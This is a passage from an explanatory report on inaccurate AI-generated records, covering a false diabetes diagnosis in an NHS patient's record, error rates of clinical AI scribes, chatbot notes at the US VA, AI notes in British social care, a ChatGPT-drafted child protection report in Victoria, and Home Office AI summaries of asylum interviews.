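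Unverified flags also spread when officials cite them as statistics. In July 2026 Trump said in a televised address that his administration had found more than 250,000 noncitizens on the rolls of four states. CNN points out that the DHS press release had called them "potential" noncitizens. DHS later acknowledged that the numbers were inflated, according to Michigan Public's *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* (2026). More than a month after the speech, the states were still asking for evidence or a complete list of names, which their officials needed to check any of the records.

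A federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the expanded system was unlawful, but in September the Supreme Court suspended that ruling while the government appeals. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before an election, so Votebeat expected in September that the Supreme Court's order would have little effect on the November midterms, but that more checks of whole voter rolls would follow them.

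## A false diabetes diagnosis in an NHS patient's record

A language model made the first mistake in a London case that Fortune reported in July 2025, whereas people made it in the watchlist and Social Security cases. A healthy man in his mid-twenties who had never shown any sign of diabetes received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with the condition. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the letter to an AI-written entry in the man's National Health Service (NHS) record.

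### The entry

When the man, whom Fortune did not name, opened the letter, he assumed it was an administrative mistake. He already had a routine blood test booked for the next day. The nurse there questioned the diagnosis, and he confirmed that he wasn't diabetic. They looked through his medical history together and found that some of the notes were AI-generated summaries. He later requested his full record and found that the entry that had introduced the diabetes was labelled "generated by Annie AI".

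Anima Health, a British company, makes Annie, a tool for general practitioner (GP) practices, which hold patients' main medical records. When a patient goes to hospital, the hospital writes to the practice. A medical summariser, usually an administrator, reads the letter and adds the important facts to the record as text and codes, standard labels that software can search for. Annie drafts the summary and suggests the codes, and a person has to review both before filing them.

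The false entry appeared around the time the man went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, so Annie was probably summarising the letter about that visit.

| | The patient | Annie's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Severe tonsillitis | Chest pain and shortness of breath |
| Heart disease | None | Likely angina |
| Diabetes | None | Type 2, diagnosed late the year before |
| Medication | None of the drugs in the entry | Several drugs, with doses and instructions |
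| Hospital | A real one | "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City |

The entry left out the tonsillitis, and nearly everything in it was made up. The address reads like placeholder text from a sample document. The model may have received an unreadable scan and produced a typical hospital letter instead of an error message, but this is a guess. Anima did not respond to Fortune's questions.

The medical part of the entry was much more believable than the address. Diabetes and heart disease often occur together, and the doses made the entry look as if its writer had read a prescription. A doctor who saw only the list of conditions might have questioned angina in a man in his twenties, but would have had less reason to question it in a 65-year-old.

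### From the record to the invitation

Nolan writes that the false entry "presumedly" triggered the screening letter. The way screening services get patients' names makes this likely, but no published document shows what triggered it.

Local diabetic eye screening services in England must use GP2DRS as the main source for their patient lists, according to the government guidance *Diabetic eye screening cohort management*. GP2DRS extracts the details of patients with a diabetes code in their GP record. Services receive a monthly update and use it to decide whom to invite, according to *Diabetic eye screening managing the screening register*. The extract replaced manual processing, and NHS Digital's *General Practice to Diabetic Retinopathy Screening (GP2DRS)* describes it as "entirely reliant on correct information" in GP systems.

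The extract selects patients by code, so a sentence about diabetes in the notes would not put anyone on the list. If the invitation came through the extract, the practice must have saved a false diabetes code along with the false summary. Some practices also refer patients by hand, so a member of staff who believed the entry could have sent his name. An unrelated mistake could also have put him on the list, but two separate errors are unlikely to have recorded the same healthy man as diabetic.

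The screening service's list holds a copy of the diagnosis from the patient's record. Nolan does not report whether the practice removed the diagnosis or whether the screening service took the man off its list. The patient had a legal right to ask for a correction, but he first had to learn that the entry existed. He found out because the diabetes screening programme sent him a letter. As far as Nolan reports, the false angina diagnosis did not lead to a letter.

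### Noticed but not corrected

Matthew Noble, a doctor who answered Fortune's questions for the NHS, said the practice's summariser had spotted the mistake before filing the entry. The summariser began an updated version, got distracted and "inadvertently saved the original version".

If that account is right, the summariser found the error during the per-record check, but it stayed in the record anyway. Telling staff to read more carefully would not have helped, because the summariser had already read carefully enough to notice the error. The failure came in the minutes between noticing the error and saving the correction, when the summariser knew the draft was wrong but nothing in it was marked as wrong.

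Noble did not describe the software's screens, but his account implies that the original draft could still be saved after the summariser started editing it. A safer design would keep one working version, with each edit overwriting the previous text and the original kept only in a history file. An interrupted summariser might still file a half-corrected entry, but could not restore the whole original with one click. The software could also block the filing of a draft with unsaved edits until the user chose to keep or discard them.

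A "reject" button would probably have helped most. Rewriting a summary takes minutes, during which the summariser can be interrupted, but clicking a button takes a second. If the click blocked the draft from being filed, a summariser who was then interrupted would leave the summary unfinished, but the false diagnosis would stay out of the record.

Other safeguards would not depend on the summariser. Software could compare the hospital's name and postcode with a directory, which would have stopped a letter from Health City. This check is inexpensive, but it would miss a false diagnosis under a real hospital's address. For a new long-term condition, the software could also show the passage in the letter that supports the code and ask the user to confirm it. A letter about tonsillitis would have had no such passage for diabetes. However, people who see dozens of confirmation boxes a day learn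 to click through them.

### Human error or machine error

Noble called the incident a "one-off case of human error" and said the practice's use of AI was limited and supervised. He said that Annie makes suggestions and a person reviews every document. Another NHS worker told Fortune that such human errors were "fairly inevitable" when a system produced completely inaccurate summaries, and that many elderly or less literate patients might never learn of a mistake.

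An invented example shows why both could be right. Suppose a practice files 20,000 letters a year, and staff correcting a draft accidentally save the original instead of the corrected version once in every 500 corrections. If 1% of drafts need correcting, staff make 200 corrections a year and file a bad draft about once every two and a half years. If 10% need correcting, they make 2,000 corrections and file four bad drafts a year, though they are just as careful. Saving the original by accident does no harm when it is accurate, so the number of harmful slips depends on how often the model makes errors as well as on how careful staff are.

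The disagreement therefore depends on how often Annie's drafts are badly wrong, and neither Noble nor the NHS worker gave a figure. The practice would have had to compare its other AI summaries with the original letters to know that this was a one-off. Noble did not mention any such review.

Annie's official classification also relies on the check working. Anima had registered it as a Class I medical device, the low-risk category that includes examination lights and bandages. Nolan reports that a clinician must review the output of AI tools in this class before anyone acts on it or files it, but by Noble's account a summariser reviewed it in this case. Brendan Delaney, a professor of medical informatics and a GP, told Fortune that software which summarises has a medical purpose because it manipulates the original text instead of passively recording it. Anima was seeking registration in the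 stricter Class 2a at the time.

Hospital letters may soon be less reliable for checking GP summaries. Chelsea and Westminster hospitals have used a language model to help write discharge letters since August 2025, and the NHS plans to offer the tool nationally, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). The Royal College of GPs wants an independent safety evaluation first. If a hospital's model invents a diagnosis and the doctor signs the letter, a GP practice could check its summary against that letter without error and still record the false diagnosis.

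### How often AI scribes make mistakes

The most relevant measurements are of AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from spoken consultations. Annie works from letters, so scribes' error rates do not apply directly to it, but the two tasks are similar.

For *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025), Draper, Cox and colleagues recorded actors performing eight standard consultations and played the recordings to seven commercial scribes between August 2024 and January 2025. They compared each note with a human-checked transcript, and four doctors rated the severity of every error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal).

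| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share of that type rated 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8% | 5.3% |
| Factual inaccuracy (substitution) | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| Hallucination (fabrication) | 7.8% | 18.8% |

All seven scribe products made mistakes. Fabrications were typically more serious than omissions, but omissions were so common that they made up 60% of the serious errors. The median number of omissions per consultation ranged from one to six, depending on the product. The median error count was zero for the headache consultation, where the doctor gave a clear diagnosis and plan, but five for a rash that needed more tests. Four products also added a diagnosis that the doctor had not made, typically a benign enlarged prostate.

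A larger test used newer versions of such tools. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements between them. At least one error survived this review in 31.3% of the notes.

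Some of these errors resemble Annie's. One patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. The patient had chest pain, so a doctor who believed the note might have withheld aspirin that the patient needed. Two products recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. Another patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. The scribes had no access to patient records, which they might have in a real clinic, but the rate was 24.8% even excluding invented identities and dates.

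The one-in-three figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues reviewed a sample of the notes under different standards, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. Their main standard was strict. One doctor upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample, but both also said that every rejected candidate they saw was a real error. Either the strict standard misses many real errors, or doctors tend to agree when someone shows them a possible mistake.

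Published error rates for similar notes can be much lower when they are counted per sentence. Fox and colleagues cite a study by researchers with ties to a vendor, in which 50 doctors found fabrications in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from model-written notes. If each sentence independently has a 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication, a 20-sentence note has a 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^20, or about 26%, chance of containing at least one. Real errors cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower that share, but a rate per sentence will nearly always sound more reassuring than a rate per note.

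These tests measured drafts, which doctors can correct before saving. For *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 British GPs in August 2025, of whom 141 used scribes. Among these users, 32% reported errors often or always, and 57% corrected errors often or almost always. Most thought the errors were minor or moderate, but 14% judged them significant to critical. Still, 80% said they spent less time on documentation, and 55% rated the notes as better than standard ones.

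These figures cover only the errors that GPs noticed, and a GP who skims the drafts will notice few. The sample was also small and made up of volunteers who had adopted the technology early, and 86% of the users had the same product, Heidi Health.

GPs reported more trouble when several people were in the room (38%), when the patient had a complex history (35%) and when the patient's main language was not English (31%). *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, a laboratory study, found that accents had no significant effect on one scribe's error count, although one kind of speech impairment sharply reduced word recognition. The accented speech came from computer-generated voices reading verified transcripts, which is much easier to follow than a conversation with an interpreter and two relatives.

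### Errors that patients noticed

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells patients that staff are responsible for checking an AI scribe's notes before adding them to the record. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, collected 44 accounts from the public for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), and several came from patients who had noticed a mistake that a professional had missed. One of these patients, a health worker, spotted a misdiagnosis in their own summary. The service eventually corrected it but told the patient it was a typo.

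In the best-known example, a patient was told they had demyelination, the nerve damage behind multiple sclerosis. The test result read "null demyelination", but the scribe had dropped the word "null". The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, which relays a Guardian report on the watchdog's warning, describes three other cases. One scribe replaced a drug with a similarly named one, and another left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. In the third case, a note recorded that a doctor had told a patient to stay on Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it.

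The Next Web argues that the errors in these patients' records were real sentences that came out slightly wrong, not hallucinated facts. That fits the missing "null" but not the Prozac, which looks like a fabrication. Someone with the test result can quickly find a missing word, but showing that a conversation never happened requires a recording or a good memory.

Healthwatch England's 44 accounts came from people who chose to write in, so they don't measure how common such errors are. One praised a clinic letter as more accurate than earlier ones. The watchdog also commissioned a representative poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026. Of the 2,795 who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% didn't know of anyone using a scribe. Many of their clinicians probably didn't use one, but a patient who doesn't know about the scribe has one less reason to read the note closely.

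Patients were finding many errors before scribes became common. Healthwatch England's *The extent and impact of inaccurate NHS patient records* (2025) reports that 23% of 1,800 adults in a representative survey in March 2025 said they had noticed inaccuracies or missing details in their medical records. Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records* reports that 9% of those who had noticed a problem had found a condition they did not have. That is about 2% of all adults, so the London patient's experience was unusual but far from unique. A further 29% of those who had noticed a problem said that a diagnosed condition was missing.

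Healthwatch England attributed these errors to inaccurate notetaking and poor links between services. The Royal College of GPs pointed to workload and inadequate IT, according to Pulse's *RCGP defends GPs as survey shows quarter of patients found ‘errors’*. Because the survey counted only errors that people had noticed, the true share of patients with errors in their records is probably higher than 23%.

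The survey behind this 23% counted people, who may have decades of notes, while the scribe test behind the 31% counted single notes, so the two figures don't show whether AI is worse. A fair comparison needs human and AI notes of the same consultations, and Fox and colleagues cite two such comparisons. In one, from a scribe vendor, 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes contained hallucinations. In the other, raters scored notes from eleven AI scribes below those of human note-takers on every measure of quality. They used a version of a scale on which raters in an earlier study had barely agreed with one another.

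Blease and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that AI scribes may produce fewer serious errors than ordinary documentation, partly because one in five American patients who read their notes had reported a mistake, and 40% of those patients thought it serious. This is weak evidence for scribes because it compares doctors' opinions of AI drafts with patients' opinions of finished notes. Healthwatch England seems right that nobody yet knows whether scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies. In *AI in NHS care* (January 2026), it asked the NHS to collect and review AI errors systematically.

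### Untraceable notes at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The London patient could trace his false diagnosis because the entry had Annie's name on it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, has no equivalent label for notes that its staff write with chatbots. The VA Office of Inspector General, the department's independent watchdog, described the problem in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

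The department gives staff two general chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which they may use with patient information. A clinician pastes in medical details with a prompt, and the chatbot drafts text for the record. The department cannot measure how often this happens, but staff had shared 135 prompts in an internal app. The inspectors classed 79 of them as clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising. The department did not centrally test the prompts for errors.

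The VA was also piloting a purpose-built scribe, which it classed as "high-impact" and therefore had to test, monitor and supervise. It did not class the chatbots that way, although staff used them for much the same job. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and made individual users responsible for the results. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot generates new text that can go straight into a patient's record. One leader said the light approach followed White House guidance to cut unnecessary bureaucracy. The guidance does ask for that, but it also asks for safeguards in proportion to the risk.

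The inspectors then searched for mentions of AI in the department's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. They found none, and they did not identify any harmed patients. But the system had no category for AI, and a safety manager who reports a wrong dose may not know that a chatbot drafted the note. If the department discovered that a popular prompt left allergies out of notes, it could not find the notes that staff had written with it.

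The inspectors used Copilot to review interview transcripts and documents, and checked its output against the originals. The VA accepted two of their three recommendations outright and the third in principle, with a target date of April 2027. It plans to add an AI category to the reporting system and train staff to recognise AI's part in an incident. It also promised "transparency mechanisms", which could include labels on AI-drafted notes. Without labels, the new category will work only when the person filing the report already suspects that the chatbot contributed to the incident.

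## AI-written notes in British social care records

Tools such as Magic Notes and Microsoft Copilot turn recorded conversations into case notes and other documents. Councils use these records to decide how much care an older person needs or whether a child is safe at home. A social worker checking an AI-written note of a home visit often relies on memory of the visit, whereas the summariser in the London diabetes case had a hospital letter to compare with the AI draft.

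The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, published a study of these tools in February 2026. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025, covering 17 councils in England and Scotland. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, said in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that most of the interviews were with social workers, and the rest were with managers who bought or evaluated the tools and with experts from industry and universities.

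### Errors that social workers found

One tool wrote that a client had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, though the client had said nothing of the kind. The social worker deleted the statement before the note went onto the council's system, so no other office could copy it. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, in Professional Social Work, quotes the social worker telling researchers that the sentence "could have had implications further on down the road" if it had gone into the file.

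Other errors did reach the files. One interviewee had seen wrong names, and remarks about someone's cat, in children's records that colleagues had not proofread properly. Another said her tool referred to children in "horrific" language, which she spent a lot of time correcting.

Whether small talk ends up in a record depends partly on the software's settings. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, told the webinar that Magic Notes fits each transcript to a template the user chooses. The template for general meetings keeps remarks about the weather and the football, while the one for formal supervision drops them. Irrelevant details are mostly a nuisance, but Bruff described social workers getting notes about pets or the weather when they needed an account of parents' arguments that were distressing a child.

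The interviews show that these errors happen and that some get past review, but not how often. None of the social workers said that AI errors had entered their own records, yet some worried about errors they saw in their colleagues' work. They were probably sincere about their own records, but they couldn't know about errors they had missed. The councils' own evaluations provided little evidence of the error rate because most focused on hours saved, although Bruff said that some better-resourced councils had looked at other measures in depth.

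The study also did not compare AI-written notes with notes that social workers wrote themselves. Parker accepts that the tools, used responsibly, might produce records at least as good as those of an overstretched social worker.

### Who checked, and for how long

The social worker who held the meeting had to check and approve the draft note before it went any further. Some read it line by line and compared it with what they remembered of talking to the child. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted it into the council's system. Even a quick read by someone who was at the meeting might catch a false report of suicidal thoughts, but is much less likely to catch a wrong date.

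Nobody had settled how much checking was enough, and staff disagreed about the risks. Some saw "loads and loads of risks", while others thought the main risk was forgetting to press record, according to a summary of the study by CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for social care law.

Managers in Dumfries and Galloway also review records to make sure that they are personal to the child or family and don't look as if AI wrote them. This may improve the tone, but a manager who wasn't at the meeting and sees only the note can't tell whether the facts are right. Removing the signs of AI could also make later readers less suspicious of the record.

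The council's staff also have to copy each note into its social work system by hand, and Morgan said he would refuse to use Magic Notes if it could do this itself. Some other councils have considered automating the transfer, which would remove a step where somebody has to look at the note.

Social workers accepted responsibility for the notes as part of their job and could face professional or legal consequences for errors the software introduced. Bruff said it was unclear who would be accountable if such an error led to a wrong decision about someone's care. It could be the social worker, but he also asked whether the companies behind the models should share the blame.

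The public also seems to care whether a social worker checks the AI's work. Jed Meers, a law lecturer at the University of York, told the webinar about an experiment in which English carers read a description of a care assessment. Their ratings fell sharply on nearly every measure when the description included an AI summary but did not mention a social worker checking it. When it did mention a check, the carers rated the process higher than manual note-taking on transparency, though lower on privacy. However, they were responding only to the statement that a check took place, which would be true even of a two-minute skim.

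### Time saved and time spent checking

Social workers had good reasons to like the tools. Some said the tools had halved the time they spent producing documents, though others saved only two or three minutes here and there. One reported seeing four times as many people a month. Several said they finished work on time and had their evenings free again, and some neurodivergent staff found the job much more manageable. Many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to type, and some thought the notes captured things they would have forgotten. Staff in Dumfries and Galloway's pilot saved up to nine hours a week on average, according to Morgan.

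Careful checking uses up some of the time these tools save. A few social workers who checked every line told the researchers that they saved none. If a council has already committed the saved hours to new cases, its staff will have to skim the notes. One manager wanted to test whether social workers could go from one home visit a day to two. In a council that had bought a tool to clear its backlog, social workers got through many more cases but still worked very long hours.

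### What the person at the meeting knows

The social worker who deleted the false report of suicidal ideation knew that the client had never mentioned suicide. If the report had stayed in the file, a colleague reading it six months later would have seen a fluent sentence about a serious risk and been careless to ignore it. The colleague could have looked for the transcript, but Dumfries and Galloway has its supplier delete transcripts within 90 days. Deletion protects families' privacy, but the note may soon be the only written account of the meeting, and it could then be checked only against the memories of the people who were there.

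Those memories get less useful if the social worker puts off the check, because people tend to forget the details of a conversation sooner than its gist. On the afternoon of a visit, a social worker may remember a mother saying that she stopped drinking in March. A week and a dozen conversations later, a note that gives the month as May could look just as right. Reading the draft may also change what the social worker remembers, because a wrong detail stated confidently can fill a gap in memory.

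Even a fresh memory is less help with omissions, because the social worker has to recall the missing point unaided.

If someone in the family is uncomfortable with being recorded, some social workers instead dictate their notes to the tool in the car afterwards. The transcript then contains only what the social worker remembered, so checking the note against it will not reveal anything the social worker got wrong or forgot.

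### Summaries that understate need

People who were at the meeting are less likely to catch a slanted summary, in which every sentence is defensible but the whole understates someone's needs. In *Evaluating gender bias*, Rickman (2025), a researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), tested for this slant using the long-term care records of 617 older people from a London council. He made a second version of each record with only the person's gender changed. Four models then summarised both versions: Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019.

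This produced 29,616 pairs of summaries, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers*, or an average of 48 per person. A model can word two summaries of the same file differently by chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation if the differences consistently lean one way across thousands of pairs.

Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* reports that Llama 3 did not use different language for men and women. Gemma did, and the differences were larger than those in the 2019 models, so a newer model is not necessarily fairer. Gemma used the words "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men, and it was more likely to leave out women's needs or describe them in milder terms. The word "despite" appeared more often for women, who were frequently described as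 managing well "despite" an impairment.

Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* describes one pair of summaries based on the same notes, except that one was about a man and the other about a woman. The 84-year-old man was described as having a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility", while the woman was described as "independent" despite her limitations. A social worker who compared the woman's summary with her file might find nothing to correct, because she did have limitations and did manage some things by herself. What the summary left out could pass as a reasonable choice of emphasis.

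This pattern cannot be seen in a single summary. Suppose a model mentions poor mobility in 70 of every 100 summaries about men, and in 60 of every 100 about women with otherwise identical files. Of the 40 women's summaries that omit it, about 30 would have omitted it for a man too. A reviewer cannot tell which ten omissions are due to gender, and someone reading a single summary has no reason to suspect that gender affected it. A test with thousands of matched pairs would show the gap clearly.

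If a council instead compared its existing summaries of men with those of women, any differences might reflect different needs. Changing only the gender rules out that explanation, but the method would miss a model that played down everyone's pain equally. It also tests only the characteristic that the researcher changes, so a council worried about ethnicity would need another set of pairs. It doesn't correct notes already on file.

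Rickman tested the models directly, without the commercial tools that councils buy. The study measured language and did not test whether women received less care. But social workers allocate care by need, so a record that understates need could plausibly lead to less help.

The findings also come from tests of 2024 models. Google responded that Gemma had reached its third generation, and Rickman acknowledged in LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* that the research "highlights issues with one model". Newer versions may have improved, but two models of the same generation gave such different results that a council would have to run the test on its own tool to find out, and repeat it whenever the supplier changed the model.

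### From a care note to court papers

Other people rely on care records long after the meeting, including in later assessments and in court. Some councils in the Ada Lovelace study banned AI transcription from assessments required by law or from safeguarding work, while others allowed it if a social worker reviewed the result. AI-written text can still influence a decision under these bans, because an assessor who writes every word by hand may rely on an AI-written note of an earlier, routine visit.

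In 2023, a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used ChatGPT to help write a report, and text from the model reached the Children's Court. The court needed the report to decide whether a young child required protection. The child's parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by OVIC, the state's privacy regulator, describes the case.

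The report said that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. It later listed the same doll among the parents' strengths, as evidence that they had provided "age-appropriate toys". The parents may well have provided the doll, but listing it as a strength misrepresented a sign of danger as good care.

The worker said they had checked and edited ChatGPT's text, and their team manager signed off the report before it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the child protection department read the report and suspected ChatGPT because of the unusual language and weak risk assessment. The problem was easier to spot than an isolated false sentence because the report contradicted itself. If it had left out the father's use of the doll, the praise for the toys would have looked ordinary.

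The department withdrew the report, gave the court a replacement and told the people affected. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child. The department could replace the court's copy because it knew which document was wrong and where it had gone.

Finding other AI-written text was much harder. The worker admitted using ChatGPT for letters, two court reports and notes in the department's case database. Senior staff reviewed all 796 cases the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100. They looked for clues such as overly positive descriptions, American spelling and inaccurate information, but sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from poor practice in the unit. The 100 cases are therefore only suspected ones, and the reviewers could easily have missed AI text that read like a normal report. They thought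 none of these cases had the same potential to distort a risk assessment as the doll report, and OVIC agreed after looking at nine examples.

The department's computer logs showed that nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023, but not what they had typed or received. When the department emailed these employees to ask how they used such tools, ten replied. OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026.

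The worker denied entering personal information into ChatGPT, but OVIC did not believe this. The department was responsible for the report's accuracy either way. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) explains that generating personal information with a tool counts as a new collection of it, and Victorian privacy rules require reasonable steps to keep collected information accurate.

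If AI-written passages had been labelled, the Victorian reviewers would have had to guess much less. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended making AI-generated care records clearly identifiable, for example with watermarks. This would be easiest with tools that a council has bought and can configure. Bruff said some British social workers were also using tools that had not been officially piloted or bought, and text pasted from those could enter a file without a label.

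## AI summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

People who claim asylum in the United Kingdom explain in an interview why they are afraid to go home. A caseworker at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, then uses the transcript and other evidence to decide whether they can stay. Since April 2026, caseworkers have also had a summary of the transcript written by a language model. They can check the summary against the full transcript, while a social worker checking a note of a home visit has to rely on memory. But the transcript can be more than 50 pages long, and the claimant, who knows the story best, never sees the summary.

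### What the tool does

The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) tool writes a short summary of the main points in a finished interview transcript. The department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes it as a way for caseworkers to get to know a case, or return to one, with less effort. The department says caseworkers cannot decide a claim using the tool alone.

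In March 2026, the campaign group Open Rights Group released a legal opinion it had commissioned, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. The opinion says the law requires caseworkers to consider every fact relevant to whether a claimant has a "well-founded" fear of persecution, and warns that the AI summary tool may leave out something crucial.

Suppose a claimant says police in his country detained him for a week in 2021, after a strike, and for one night in 2023, when they asked about his brother. A summary that mentions only the 2021 detention would contain no false statements, but a caseworker who relied on it might conclude that the police had lost interest in him long before he left.

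### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tried the tool in two of its decision-making units during two eight-week phases between May and October 2024. In the first phase, 60 caseworkers had summaries and 15 worked without them. In the second, 45 had summaries and 15 did not. Across both phases, caseworkers logged 334 cases in the test group and 95 in the comparison group. The department chose the two units because they were available, so their work may not have been typical.

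Caseworkers in the test group spent 23 minutes less on each transcript on average, a saving of 32%. That implies about 49 minutes per transcript, against 72 in the comparison group. The caseworkers reported these times themselves, so the figures may be slightly off.

After the first phase, 26 of the 60 test users answered a survey. Most said the summary helped them understand a case quickly (77%) and that they would keep using the tool (65%), but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. The summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, so anyone who doubted a date had to search the transcript for it. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said they saved very little time without them.

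Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. If the 334 logged cases are those that remained, the specialists removed about 33 of 367 summaries. According to the legal opinion, nobody outside the department knows what standard the specialists applied, or whether the rejected summaries contained invented information or were just poor summaries.

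Some caseworkers (23%) also said they were not fully confident in the summaries that passed. Open Rights Group cites this as a finding about "caseworkers", but the figure appears to come from the 26 survey replies, which would make it six people.

### Decision quality with and without screening

The evaluation concluded that the tool did not affect the quality of decisions. Reviewers had used the department's normal quality assurance system to check a sample of decisions from each group, and upheld a similar proportion in both. They attributed none of the poor decisions to the tool.

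In the pilot, specialists read every summary and discarded the bad ones, so this result reflects both the tool and their review. After the rollout, caseworkers began receiving summaries that no specialist had read. The pilot can't show how these unreviewed summaries affect decisions.

A small effect would also have been hard to detect in this test. If 9% of summaries are bad and one in ten of those leads to a wrong decision, then without any screening the tool would cause wrong decisions in 0.9% of cases, or about one in a sample of 100. The evaluation does not give its sample size, but a difference that small could easily be hidden by the ordinary mistakes in both groups. Across tens of thousands of claims, the same rate would affect hundreds of people.

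The evaluators also asked 11 caseworkers whether they relied on the summaries too much. None felt that a summary had influenced a decision, but a caseworker who never learns that a summary left out a detention cannot tell whether the omission affected the decision.

The evaluation was fairly clear about its limits and recommended fixing the tool's known problems before any full rollout, monitoring accuracy continuously in the early stages, and doing a full evaluation afterwards. In April 2026 an MP asked what the department knew about the error rates of its asylum tools. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, gave the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% in a written parliamentary answer, *Asylum* (2026).

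The tool went live on 27 April. In answer to another question that month, about how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence and that quality checks on decisions cover whether caseworkers considered every document submitted. He also said the department was setting up evaluation and feedback arrangements, including an inbox for reporting errors. None of these steps would stop a bad summary from reaching a caseworker.

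### The checks since the rollout

Home Office specialists checked some summaries after the tool went live. Illingworth (2026) reports the results in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, using the department's answers to freedom of information requests. The specialists examined 203 summaries, passing 139 and failing 45. Any summary that failed or was flagged went to a second review, where reviewers examined 56 and failed 30.

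The passes and failures in the first review add up to 184, which leaves 19 summaries without a result. Illingworth does not explain them. Specialists may have flagged them for a second opinion without failing them, but adding them to the 45 failures would make 64 candidates for the second review, eight more than the reviewers examined. Eight may still have been waiting, or specialists may never have finished marking some of the 19.

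The failure rate depends on how one counts these 19, and on whether the second review replaces the first.

| How to count the results | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| First review, none of the 19 failed | 45 / 203 | 22% |
| First review, leaving out the 19 | 45 / 184 | 24% |
| First review, all of the 19 failed | 64 / 203 | 32% |
| Only failures at the second review | 30 / 203 | 15% |

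The last row assumes that all 56 summaries in the second review came from the original 203. Open Rights Group appears to assume the same, since it gives failure rates of 22% and 15% for the two stages, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The campaign group also said the specialists' exact procedure was unclear. If the second review corrected mistakes in the first, 15% is the better estimate of the failure rate. If it covered only the worst cases, or only rewritten summaries, the two figures measure different things.

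### How precise the 22% is

Even if specialists marked every summary perfectly, a sample of 203 could by chance include more or fewer bad ones than usual. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, using a method that would capture that rate in about 95 of every 100 random samples. The textbook formula is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), where *p* is the share that failed and *n* is the number checked. With *p* = 45/203 = 0.222, this gives 0.222 ± 0.057, or 16.5% to 27.9%. The Wilson method, which is usually more accurate for samples of this size, gives a similar range of 17.0% to 28.4%.

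The interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling, and it assumes that the specialists picked summaries at random. If they concentrated on long interviews, new users or cases that had already caused problems, the true rate across all summaries could be well below 17%. If they mostly picked short, simple interviews, it could be above 28%.

Open Rights Group says that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. This figure assumes about 70,000 cases, which is the department's monthly average of 17,515 multiplied by four. The department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The tool went live on 27 April, so about 3.1 months would be a fairer multiplier, giving nearly 55,000 cases and a share of about 0.4%. The share would be higher still if some of those cases did not need a summary.

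A random sample of 203 gives almost the same margin of error for 55,000 summaries as for 5,000, so the small share sampled is not what makes the estimate imprecise. But, as with any sample audit, nearly all the other summaries go unchecked. If the tool did produce 55,000 summaries and the sample was representative, about 12,000 of them would have failed the specialists' first review. The inbox for caseworkers received seven reports in four months. Illingworth takes this as evidence about the inbox rather than the summaries' accuracy, which seems right, because a busy caseworker who spots a mistake can rely on the transcript and move on without reporting it.

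### How an omission can pass

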